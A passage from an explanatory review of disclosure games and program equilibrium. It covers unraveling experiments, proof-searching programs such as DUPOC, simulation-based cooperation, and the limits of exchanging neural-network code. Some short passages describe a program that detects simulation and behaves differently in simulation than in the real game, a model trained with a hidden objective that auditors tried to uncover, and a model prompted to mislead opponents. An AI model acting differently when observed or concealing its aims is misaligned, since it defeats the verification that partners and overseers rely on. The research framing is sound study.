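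- Only a buyer with value 1 proves its value, and the seller lowers the price to 1 for that buyer. Silence means that the value is 2 or 3, and the seller's best price is still 2. Every buyer gets the object, and a buyer with value 3 still gains 1.
- The seller assumes that a silent buyer has value 3 and charges 3. Buyers with values 1 and 2 then prove their values and pay exactly that much. Every buyer gets the object, but none of them gains anything.

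Both outcomes are efficient, so efficiency alone does not determine whether a disclosure arrangement is good for the agents who disclose. A buyer who could choose between these equilibria would want the one in which buyers reveal low values and keep high values private.

An agent might also commit to a disclosure rule before it learns its type. Suppose it is good with probability 0.3 and bad otherwise, and a receiver will approve it if the chance that it is good is at least 0.5. Without commitment, a good agent proves that it is good, so the receiver approves 30 percent of agents. Suppose the agent instead commits never to prove that it is good, and to prove that it is bad in four out of seven bad cases. Then 60 percent of agents stay silent, and the receiver approves them all because half of them are good.

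This works only if the agent cannot go back on the rule, because a bad agent that is supposed to disclose would rather stay silent. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) cites a result by Titova and Zhang about agents who care only about what the receiver does. Such an agent can do equally well without commitment exactly when some best rule involves no randomness and never gives the agent less than proving its type would. In this example, with only two types, the best rule has to be random, so the agent needs commitment.

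### How people disclose in experiments

Unraveling requires receivers to be suspicious of silence, and people are often not suspicious enough. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2018) reviews earlier experiments, in which senders typically revealed less than the theory predicts. In a 2016 experiment by Jin and colleagues, receivers judged silent senders too generously, which gave senders a reason to stay silent. In the four-type example, if the receiver kept paying 2.5 for silence, types 1 and 2 would never disclose, and the receiver would overpay them by 1 on average.

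Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. Fréchette and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which Mathios looked at salad dressings before and after a law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, low-fat dressings had labels, but a range of high-fat dressings did not. Sales of the fattest dressings fell once they had to carry labels, which suggests that shoppers had not assumed the worst about them.

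Fréchette and colleagues' experiment tested what happens when senders can commit. A receiver had to guess which of two states was true, and the sender earned money only if the receiver guessed "high". The sender first announced a public plan for what to say in each state, then learned the state and, with a known probability, got the chance to change the plan secretly. Some senders could lie, while others could only report the true state or send no message.

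In theory, commitment has opposite effects under these two rules. Senders who can lie should use it to make themselves believable, so receivers learn more, while those who cannot lie should use it to hide good news some of the time, as in the example of the agent seeking approval, so receivers learn less. With full commitment, receivers should learn the same amount under both rules.

Behaviour changed in the predicted directions, but by less than the theory implies. With full commitment, receivers learned much more when senders could not lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute this partly to senders finding it harder to hide good news strategically than to lie about bad news. Some senders made their messages less informative without gaining from it. The results come from a draft marked preliminary and incomplete, but they suggest that banning false statements can make people more open than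 a model of perfectly strategic senders would predict.

Peled and colleagues studied disclosure in negotiation by having 260 students and 143 online workers play a version of their revelation game based on a board game called Colored Trails. Players had to reach a goal square by spending coloured chips, and each had chips that the other needed. Each player had two possible goals, and only that player knew which one was real. Before bargaining, both players decided simultaneously whether to reveal their real goal. One player then proposed an exchange of chips, which the other could reject and then make a final counter-offer.

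On one of the two boards, a player was missing either one chip or two, depending on its goal. A player missing two chips could expect a more generous offer, so everyone wanted to appear to need two. Peled and colleagues show that this board has an equilibrium in which all players reveal their goals, because the others would assume that a silent player needed only one chip. But it also has an equilibrium in which nobody reveals anything.

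In the first report by Peled and colleagues, which covered 228 students, 46 percent of players missing two chips revealed their goal, compared with 37 percent of those missing one. Unraveling predicts a difference in this direction, but more than half of the players with good reason to reveal their goals stayed silent. Many of the silent players bluffed. In 65 percent of games on this board, players who needed one chip hid their goal and asked for more chips than they needed.

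Peled and colleagues also built a software agent called SIGAL, which learned from earlier games what offers people would accept. A version that always revealed its goal gained an average of 114 points over 52 games, and a version that never did gained 118 over 58 games, which is not a significant difference. However, the agent used what people told it. On the board with unequal goals, the version that never revealed its goal asked for 125 points for itself when its human opponent had revealed a goal, and 115 when the opponent had not.

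Even so, people did better against SIGAL than against one another, gaining an average of 112 points instead of 91. In the first report, 2 percent of games with the agent ended without a deal, compared with 27 percent of games between people. The agent's advantage came from better offers, since it did equally well whether or not it revealed its goal. The figures for human pairs are also unreliable. The first report had only 22 games between people for comparison, and found that they accepted 14 percent of each other's final offers, while the journal version gives 63 percent. Participants also received fixed pay, so they lost points but no money when they revealed a goal to a tough opponent.

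*Reasoning about Goal Revelation in Human Negotiation* (Dsouza, Gal and colleagues, 2013) did tie pay to performance, but with only 22 participants. They played a version of the same board game in which players took turns making offers. Ten people could only make, accept or reject offers. The other twelve could also ask for the other player's goal, and that player could reveal it truthfully or make a new offer instead. Both groups played the same 65 games.

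| | With questions about goals | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Average gain, all games** | 72 | 62 |
| **Average gain, games in which someone revealed a goal** | 49 | 32 |
| **Games in which only this group reached a deal** | 16 | 7 |

Players usually revealed their goals when asked, and those who asked generally used the answers to help them. Players who could not reach their goal without the other's help benefited most, gaining 56 points on average, compared with 35 in the same games without questions. These results are more encouraging than SIGAL's tougher demands would suggest, but the evidence is weak. Dsouza and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant, but if questions had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would still occur about 9 percent of the time. The article's counts of how often players revealed their goals are also inconsistent.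 It lists 49 games with at least one revelation, which would be 75 percent of the total, but elsewhere gives the proportion as 43 percent.

None of these experiments paired two artificial agents, and none let a software agent decide whether to reveal its goal to a real opponent. SIGAL's choice was fixed in advance. Dsouza and colleagues designed a decision procedure for asking about goals, but they evaluated it on a simulation of human behaviour. We therefore don't know whether artificial agents would be as suspicious of silence as unraveling requires, or as generous as people often are. Agents from different developers might also interpret silence differently, and the cost example shows that such differences can change which types disclose.

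The negotiation experiments also made disclosure unusually easy. A player's only private information was the location of its goal square, so revealing it exposed nothing else, and the software guaranteed that any answer was true. An AI system's utility function may be much harder to state or prove, and harder to separate from information that an opponent could exploit. Players could not reveal part of a goal, so the experiments did not test partial disclosure.

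## Writing a program that cooperates only with cooperators

Tennenholtz's identical-code program makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. A more useful program would cooperate with any program that cooperates in return, even if their code differs. Researchers have designed programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and programs that run the other program to see what it does.

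### Comparing the text

Suppose two companies agree to submit the identical-code program, and an engineer at one of them adds a comment, a note to human readers that the computer skips. Both programs still follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so each program defects and both companies get 0 instead of 2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that the same thing happens when someone from a different community writes a slightly different version of the program.

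A designer could delete comments and standardise variable names before comparing the texts, but this helps only with differences that the designer foresaw. No general procedure can determine whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. The designer could also give each program a list of approved partners, but DiGiovanni and Clifton note that programs that depend on their partners' identity cannot cooperate robustly with others that would make the same decisions.

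However, comparing texts takes almost no computation and can support a very wide range of agreements. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, a result showing that every combination of payoffs in some large set can be sustained in equilibrium. Here the set contains every combination that is feasible, meaning that some choice of independent strategies produces it, and individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least its *minimax* payoff. This is the most a player can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 0, because the other player can always defect.

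These agreements can be very unequal. With the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other does. If Row cooperates with probability *x* and Column with probability *y*, Row gets 3*y* − *x* and Column gets 3*x* − *y*. Matching programs could have Row always cooperate and Column cooperate only half the time, giving Row 0.5 and Column 2.5. Row would still have no reason to submit a different program, because Column's program would then defect and leave Row with at most 0.

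Tennenholtz's programs make their random choices separately, so they cannot use a shared coin toss. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet removed this limit for two-player games in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). They had in mind commitments between human institutions, such as legal contracts and promises to match a competitor's price. According to Critch and colleagues, the commitment devices in that paper are deterministic, but their designers may choose among them at random. The theorem covers every individually rational pair of payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, including with a shared coin.

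For example, suppose two firms can enter a market worth 4 to a firm that enters alone, and both get 0 if both enter or neither does. If each enters with probability 1/2, each expects 1. Instead, let each firm choose at random between a device labelled 0 and one labelled 1. The devices read both labels. The first firm enters if the labels match, and the second enters if they differ, so each firm expects 2. Neither can improve its odds by choosing a particular label, since the other's label is random. If a firm submits an unrecognised device, the other firm's device enters, so the deviator gets 0.

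### Searching for a proof

The best-known program that searches for proofs is DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It has a limit *k* on the length of the proofs it considers:

```
DUPOC(k), given the text of the opponent's program:
    for every text of at most k characters:
        if the text is a valid proof that
        the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k):
            cooperate and stop
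    defect
```

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so the system can express statements about what a program will do. The limit *k* guarantees that the search ends.

DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates if *k* is large enough for it to find a short proof that the program will cooperate. With a limit of 10 characters, it would find no proof and defect. Critch and colleagues consider a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, more than enough for a proof about such a simple opponent. DUPOC defects against a program that always defects, because no proof that the program will cooperate exists at any length.

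No opponent can exploit DUPOC by defecting while DUPOC cooperates. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. Because the proof system is *sound*, meaning that every statement it proves is true, the opponent then does cooperate. This holds regardless of how the opponent works.

When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both cooperate if *k* is large. This outcome isn't obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it proves that the other will, which seems to require a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 percent predicted that the proof search would run out and both copies would defect.

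### How two copies of DUPOC come to cooperate

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*. In symbols, with □*P* for "*P* is provable" and ⊢ for "the system proves", ⊢ (□*P* → *P*) implies ⊢ *P*.

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, whereas DUPOC searches only proofs of up to *k* characters. In 2019, Critch proved a version for proofs of bounded length. Let *P*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*. Suppose the system can prove that, for every *k* above some threshold, *P*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then there is another threshold above which *P*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters.

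To apply this, let *P*(*k*) be the statement "DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with its own copy".

1. Suppose that *P*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters. DUPOC(*k*) checks every text of that length, so it finds the proof.
2. Having found a proof that its opponent cooperates, DUPOC(*k*) cooperates. So *P*(*k*) is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on DUPOC's own code, so the proof system can carry out the same reasoning. It can therefore prove that *P*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* characters.
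4. By the bounded theorem, *P*(*k*) has such a proof whenever *k* is large enough.
5. Both copies find it and cooperate.

Step 3 shows only that the programs cooperate if there is a proof that they do. The theorem shows that such a proof exists, and it avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then the programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ is provable. Then the system can also prove that Ψ is provable, and the two together give a proof that the programs cooperate. By step 3, they then cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, the programs cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This argument is itself a proof of Ψ, so Ψ is provable and the programs cooperate. The bounded version also requires checking that all these proofs are short enough.

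A pair of DUPOC programs is a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and a deviator could get 3 only by defecting while DUPOC cooperates, which the soundness of the proof system rules out. Changing a comment no longer matters, because the argument depends on what the programs do. Critch and colleagues report that DUPOC cooperates with a broad class of programs, roughly those that always cooperate with partners whose cooperation is easy to verify. However, DUPOC defects against a cooperative program if proving that it cooperates takes more than *k* characters.

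### Programs that behave unexpectedly

CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", reverses DUPOC's rule. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never defects against a cooperator. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when *k* is large, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC. The derivation is the same as before, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". A proof that CUPOD defects against its copy would make it defect, and by the bounded theorem such a proof exists.

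Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their records to each other, a prediction of defection can become self-fulfilling. An organisation that expects to become transparent should therefore first adopt the rule "we cooperate once we know that they will". Two organisations with this rule could exchange inspection records and sign a statement that both will cooperate. This statement would trigger the policies they already had, without being a contract.

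Small changes to the condition a program tries to prove can have large effects. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Critch and colleagues prove that it cooperates with DUPOC and with a copy of itself, though two copies might seem likely to wait for each other forever. They also introduce DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". As an easy example, they say that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

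Duclaux and colleagues show that this example is wrong. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects can be quickly extended to a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". DIMCID would find that second proof and defect. A proof that it defects would therefore lead it to defect, and by the bounded theorem, it defects against every opponent once *k* is large enough. Specialists had misjudged how a program a few lines long would act with the simplest possible partner, so a designer shouldn't rely on intuition about what such code will do.

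These results do not require certainty about the other program. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. Two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or *q*² if their random choices are independent. At *q* = 0.9, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.81.

### DUPOC against its mirror image

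Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD but could not prove it. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, which suggests that they take opposite actions. The swap does not prove this, because it leaves the proof checker unchanged, and a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about defection.

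Duclaux and colleagues constructed a proof system in which this cannot happen. It has one symbol for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the actions in both programs therefore reverses what both do.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the same two programs are still playing. If both cooperated before the swap, both would defect after it, which is impossible because the same pair cannot have two different outcomes. The same argument rules out mutual defection. Exactly one of them must therefore cooperate, and it cannot be DUPOC, because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. With the standard payoffs, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1, whatever the value of *k*.

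The proof applies to this proof system, and others may lack the symmetry. But it shows that DUPOC does not always cooperate with a program that cooperates with it. CUPOD cooperates because its search for a proof fails, and DUPOC cannot prove that failure within its limit.

### What machine-checked proofs settle and leave open

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The code has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents over two months. Lean checks the agents' work, but readers still have to trust Lean itself and an existing library of results in logic, and to agree that ten basic definitions correctly describe the programs and the proof system.

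Critch had assumed that the work needed to check a proof inside the system grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that, in their own system, it grows at most as a fixed power of the length. They showed that this weaker bound is enough for two copies of DUPOC to cooperate.

They then examined every pairing among twelve programs, including each program against a copy of itself. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how hard it is to prove that a search will fail.

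One of the nine involves a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent's code is CUPOD's. Against DUPOC, its search fails and it cooperates. But DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove, within *k* characters, that the other program's search of up to *k* characters will fail. Otherwise, DUPOC defects and gets a payoff of 3.

A failed proof search doesn't always have a proof of its failure within the same length limit. Consider a program that searches for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It can't find a proof, because it would then cooperate and the system would have proved something false. The search therefore fails and the program defects. No proof of this failure can exist within the same limit, because it would also prove that the program defects, and the search would have found it.

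The nine open pairings are hard to settle because of the *bounded consistency problem*. A sound proof system never proves a contradiction, and for any length *n* it can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction of that length. Nobody knows whether it can do so in about *n* characters. If DUPOC could find the proof it needs in the example above, the answer would be yes.

The problem also affects a refinement of DUPOC. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, whose presence could otherwise let defectors survive. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with limited computing power was possible. Duclaux and colleagues built one, but whether it cooperates with its own copy depends on the answer to the bounded consistency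 problem. A designer who wants others to be able to verify that a program will cooperate should therefore avoid making its cooperation depend on a search failing to find a proof.

### Whether populations adopt DUPOC

Players may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues studied this problem with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, a tit-for-tat program and the programs that always cooperate or always defect. They used the standard payoffs and provisionally assumed that the proofs needed in the open pairings are too long to find.

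The equilibria fall into three groups. Both players always cooperate in the first and always defect in the second. The third contains a single equilibrium, which mixes three programs and leads to mutual cooperation with probability 11/18. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players submit it with probability at least 1/9.

In a simulation of evolution, a program's share of the population grew whenever it earned more than the average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DUPOC survived alongside both the tit-for-tat program and the program that always cooperates. These three programs cooperate with one another and so earn the same amount.

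The unconditional cooperators depend on DUPOC for protection against defectors. In a population containing only these two programs, an invader that always defects gets 3 from each unconditional cooperator and 0 from each DUPOC. It earns more than the 2 that the other programs get from cooperating with each other if unconditional cooperators make up over two-thirds of the population.

Full cooperation was slightly less common under other conditions. It occurred in 959 of the 1,000 populations if the proofs in the open pairings were short enough to find, and in 975 when the researchers added two hostile programs, one that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD and one that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC. The second program benefits defectors but not DUPOC. The researchers chose all of these programs themselves, so the results show what can happen in a small collection and may not hold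 for the programs that real designers would submit.

### What proof search costs

DUPOC searches through possible texts in alphabetical order, and their number grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ texts of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues say that the search order doesn't affect the theorem. If designers put the proof of mutual cooperation at the start of the list, both programs would find it in a fraction of a second. Heuristics like those in existing proof software might also handle partners whose code differs somewhat. Critch and colleagues left open the problem of getting two copies of DUPOC to run and cooperate on an ordinary computer.

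Duclaux and colleagues considered it impractical to run the searches, so they proved what the outcomes would be instead. Cooper and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove much about the output of a large neural network.

### Running the other program

A program can avoid proofs altogether by running its opponent and copying the result. If both programs do this, however, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a small random chance of stopping:

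```
given the text of the opponent's program:
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent's program on this program's text
        and do whatever it does
```

When two copies meet, each starts a chain of simulations. Eventually a program in the chain cooperates without simulating anything, and every program before it copies that action, so both players cooperate with certainty. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. He also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single encounter.

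Suppose that one player submits this program and the other deviates to a program that cooperates with it with probability *q*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Since each player gains 3 from the other's cooperation and loses 1 by cooperating, the deviator expects

3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

If ε is below 2/3, the deviator's payoff increases with *q*, so it does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. A pair of these programs is then an equilibrium. At ε = 0.05, a program that always defects gets only 0.15.

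A smaller ε makes defection less profitable but lengthens the chain of simulations, which averages 1/ε runs, including the original program's.

| ε | Payoff from always defecting | Average number of runs in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 100 |

Some chains are much longer than the average. At ε = 0.05, about 0.6 percent of chains contain more than 100 runs, so a strict time limit would occasionally cut one off. Critch and colleagues argue that proof search could be faster than simulation if programs first tried the statements that break the loop.

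Unlike DUPOC, Oesterheld's program loses a little to a program that always defects, because it cooperates with probability ε and so gets −ε on average. It could lose more to a program that can detect that it is being simulated, perhaps from a clock or the computer's memory. That program could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, for a payoff of 3. The calculation above assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in both.

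Oesterheld's program and DUPOC can also cooperate with each other. Suppose there is a short proof that DUPOC cooperates with Oesterheld's program. Oesterheld's program either cooperates at once or copies DUPOC, so it would be certain to cooperate, and DUPOC could prove this and cooperate in return. The existence of the proof would therefore make its conclusion true, as it does when DUPOC meets its own copy. However, Oesterheld's program would have to run DUPOC's entire search each time it simulated DUPOC.

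### When one simulation is not enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single simulation deters defection because losing the other player's cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 3, while defecting raises it by only 1. In other games, a single simulation may not be enough. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. Both players would rather have the money sent and $4 returned than have player 1 keep the $3, because player 1 then gets $4 and player 2 gets $2.

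Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2's program is greedy with probability *g*, player 2 expects (1 − *g*)(2 + 4*g*) dollars. At *g* = 1/4 this is $2.25, which is more than the $2 it would get by always returning the money. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2 expects (1 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*) dollars. This is never more than $2, so player 2 does best by always returning the money.

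With three players, Oesterheld's program may never finish. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, and ε is small, each run starts almost two more on average. Cooper and colleagues show that this can happen whenever ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.05, the process finishes only about 5 percent of the time.

Simulating one other player at random works in some games. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that copies a randomly chosen player can sustain cooperation, because anyone who defects hurts everybody. This method fails when punishment must target a particular player. If player 2 defects in a simulation, the program cannot determine whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

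Cooper and colleagues solve this by fixing the length of the process in advance. All the programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and count how many come before the first number below ε. If the count *T* is 0, a program makes its opening move. Otherwise, it runs all the programs on shortened copies of the list. These have counts from *T* − 1 down to 0, so the process must end. The program now has a record of *T* simulated rounds and can respond to it as a player in a repeated game would, for example by punishing whoever defected first. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so saving their results keeps the expected running time manageable.

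With a shared list of random numbers, these programs can let any number of players sustain every combination of payoffs they could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets more than its minimax payoff. DiGiovanni and Clifton separately extended Oesterheld's program to several players with private information.

### What simulation cannot sustain

For programs that have only their own random numbers, Cooper and colleagues prove a weaker folk theorem. It covers games in which a player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's action. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game. The theorem does not hold in some games where two players must act together to punish.

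In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the other two cooperate, the defector escapes with 14 and the cooperators get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split and everyone gets 9 after the fee. A single pirate who hires a lawyer cannot stop a defector.

Suppose pirate 1's program defects three-quarters of the time, using a random number that stays the same throughout another program's simulations. Each of the other two pirates' simulations will show either consistent defection or none, so each program detects the defection with probability 3/4. Because their random numbers are independent, both detect it with probability only 9/16. Suppose they hire the lawyer when both detect it. Pirate 1 then gets 9 if they hire the lawyer; otherwise, it gets 14 when it defects and 10 when it cooperates. Its average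 payoff is about 11.2 when it defects and 9.4 when it cooperates, or 10.75 overall, more than the 10 it would get from always cooperating. If the others punish it by defecting instead, its average payoff is still about 10.66.

Longer or cleverer simulations cannot fix this. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs cannot make full cooperation an equilibrium in the pirates' game if they learn about one another only through simulation and are certain to halt whatever actions the others take. Programs that check for identical code can, because the other two programs are certain to detect any change to pirate 1's text. Simulation tolerates differences in code but supports fewer agreements, and exactly which ones it can support is an open question.

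### Choosing between the designs

The best design depends partly on which programs the other players are likely to submit. The table gives the average payoff of each design in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, with a large *k* for DUPOC and ε = 0.05 for Oesterheld's program.

| Opponent | Identical-code program | DUPOC | Oesterheld's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its own exact copy** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
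| **Its own copy with a changed comment** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Always defects** | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| **Identical-code program** | 2 | 0 | −0.05 |
| **DUPOC** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Oesterheld's program** | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |

If one organisation controls every copy and can keep them identical, comparing texts is the simplest choice, and it also works in games like the pirates'. Independent designers need a program that can cooperate with code different from its own. DUPOC gives the stronger guarantee, since no opponent can exploit it, but the opponent's code must be simple enough to prove things about. Oesterheld's program can handle code that nobody understands, provided the code runs in reasonable time and cannot detect that it is being simulated.

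## Why complex systems cannot simply exchange source code

Unlike most AI systems, the programs in the previous examples are a few lines long and written to be read. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) called the transparency and commitment abilities in their model "inaccessible to current systems" and offered the model as an upper bound on what agents could achieve. An AI system that tries to share its code may fall short of that bound because others cannot read the code or predict what it will do. The code may also reveal too much or determine only part of what the system does, and the other side's program may not recognise it.

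### Behaviour that lies in the weights

A neural network gets its behaviour from numbers called *weights*, which training sets through many small adjustments. The code that uses the weights can be short, and it mostly multiplies and adds. For example, a toy network could have weights *w* and *b* and an input *s* that is 1 if the network expects its opponent to cooperate and 0 otherwise. It cooperates when *ws* + *b* is above 0.

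| *w* | *b* | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | Cooperates only if it expects cooperation |
| −2 | 1 | Cooperates only if it expects defection |
| 0 | 1 | Always cooperates |

The code is the same in all three cases, so a partner who received only the code could not tell a reciprocator from its opposite. The partner also needs the weights. Two weights are easy to interpret, but Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small language model, has about 7 billion. Reading them at one per second would take more than 200 years, and a single weight usually means nothing by itself.

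Researchers can now extract some information from weights. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal step representing Texas. Replacing it with California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

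Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team with neither failed. This is encouraging, but the successful teams relied on more than the weights, and an agent judging a stranger's network would probably have no training data and much less time.

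Some methods avoid the need to understand the weights. A program can check whether two files of weights are identical, or run the other network to see what it does. A network can also write a short program to act on its behalf, and its owner can disclose only that program. If the program alone chooses the action, the other side doesn't need to understand the network. This works well when the decision is simple. A program that must judge whether a contractor's work meets the agreed standard might need to consult the network, and the weights would then matter again.

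### Limits on prediction

Even readable code can be impossible to predict. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly, for any two programs, whether the first would cooperate with the second. A designer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem extends this conclusion to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs.

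A cautious agent does not have to classify every program, though. DUPOC defects whenever it fails to find a proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues consider this a strength, because it gives other designers a reason to write code that is easy to verify.

Limited computing power is a more practical problem. In one of Critch and colleagues' examples, CUPOD, an agent that cooperates by default, can search only for proofs of up to 10 characters. It finds no proof that an unconditional defector will defect, so it cooperates and gets −1. An agent that runs out of time still has to act, so its designer must choose a safe default.

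Analyzing a partner's code may also lower an agent's overall payoff. Suppose that reading the code reduces the payoff by 0.5, and that the agent cooperates only with partners it can verify, earning 2 when it cooperates and 0 when it defects. If 40 percent of partners pass, the agent expects 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.3. If only 20 percent pass, it expects −0.1 and would do better to defect without reading the code.

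Designers face the same difficulty when choosing a program, because they need to know what the alternatives would do. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to model designers as being in equilibrium if those designers cannot foresee the outcome of a single game.

### What the code gives away

Two agents can exchange code without exchanging equally useful information. Suppose an object is worth 10 to its seller and 90 to a buyer. The buyer's program contains the rule "accept any price up to 90". The seller's program searches the buyer's code for this limit and demands that price. The buyer pays 90 and gains nothing, whereas at a price of 50 each would have gained 40. Both sides disclosed their code, but the seller's code didn't need to contain the seller's value for the object.

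A designer can reduce this risk by keeping private values out of the program, or by using a program that no opponent can exploit, such as DUPOC. Neither solution transfers easily to a neural network. Removing a private fact from the weights is much harder than deleting a line of code. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also privately test thousands of offers on the copy, then make the worst one it accepts.

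Disclosure can also weaken an agent's ability to punish. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss a 2012 model by Peters and Szentes in which agents reveal their types unconditionally and punish anyone who does not do the same. A defector can exploit what it knows about its punishers, so agents that disclose unconditionally can sustain fewer agreements than agents that disclose only to committed partners.

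### Programs that do not recognise each other

Two programs can each be willing to cooperate and still defect against each other, as the identical-code program and DUPOC do. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, Peters and Szentes objected to program equilibrium for this reason. If programs recognise only specific partners, their agreement may break down when a new design appears.

Critch and colleagues' results hold even when the agents use different programming languages, because a formal proof can describe a program in any of them. But each program must still meet the other's definition of a cooperator.

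Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether a language model could write programs more tolerant of differences. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that judge the opponent's code by its similarity to their own, using tools such as keyword searches. The two programs in each pair came from separate requests and played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

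However, the same model wrote both programs from the same instructions, which suggested cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat programs that start by cooperating will never defect against each other, even if neither can interpret the other's code. The result therefore does not show that programs by different developers would recognise each other.

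### Everything outside the code

An AI agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, its memory and the tools it can use. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed the effect of the prompt by giving one language model, Kimi K2, three sets of instructions. One told it to maximise its score, another to do so as cooperatively as possible, and the third to mislead its opponent where this would help. The model wrote noticeably different programs in each case. Someone who inspected only the weights could not have known which of these agents they were facing.

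Updates are also a problem. In the same experiment, the agents rewrote their programs before each match, so while writing, an agent could study only the opponent's previous program, which the opponent was about to replace.

Agents could deal with this by disclosing their whole configuration, including the weights, prompt, memory, tools and permissions, and freezing it until the interaction ends. Freezing is difficult for an agent that searches the web, since its behaviour depends on pages that other people can change. Freezing also prevents the developer from fixing faults. The other side must still verify that the configuration it has seen is the one that will run.

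### How well language models read short programs

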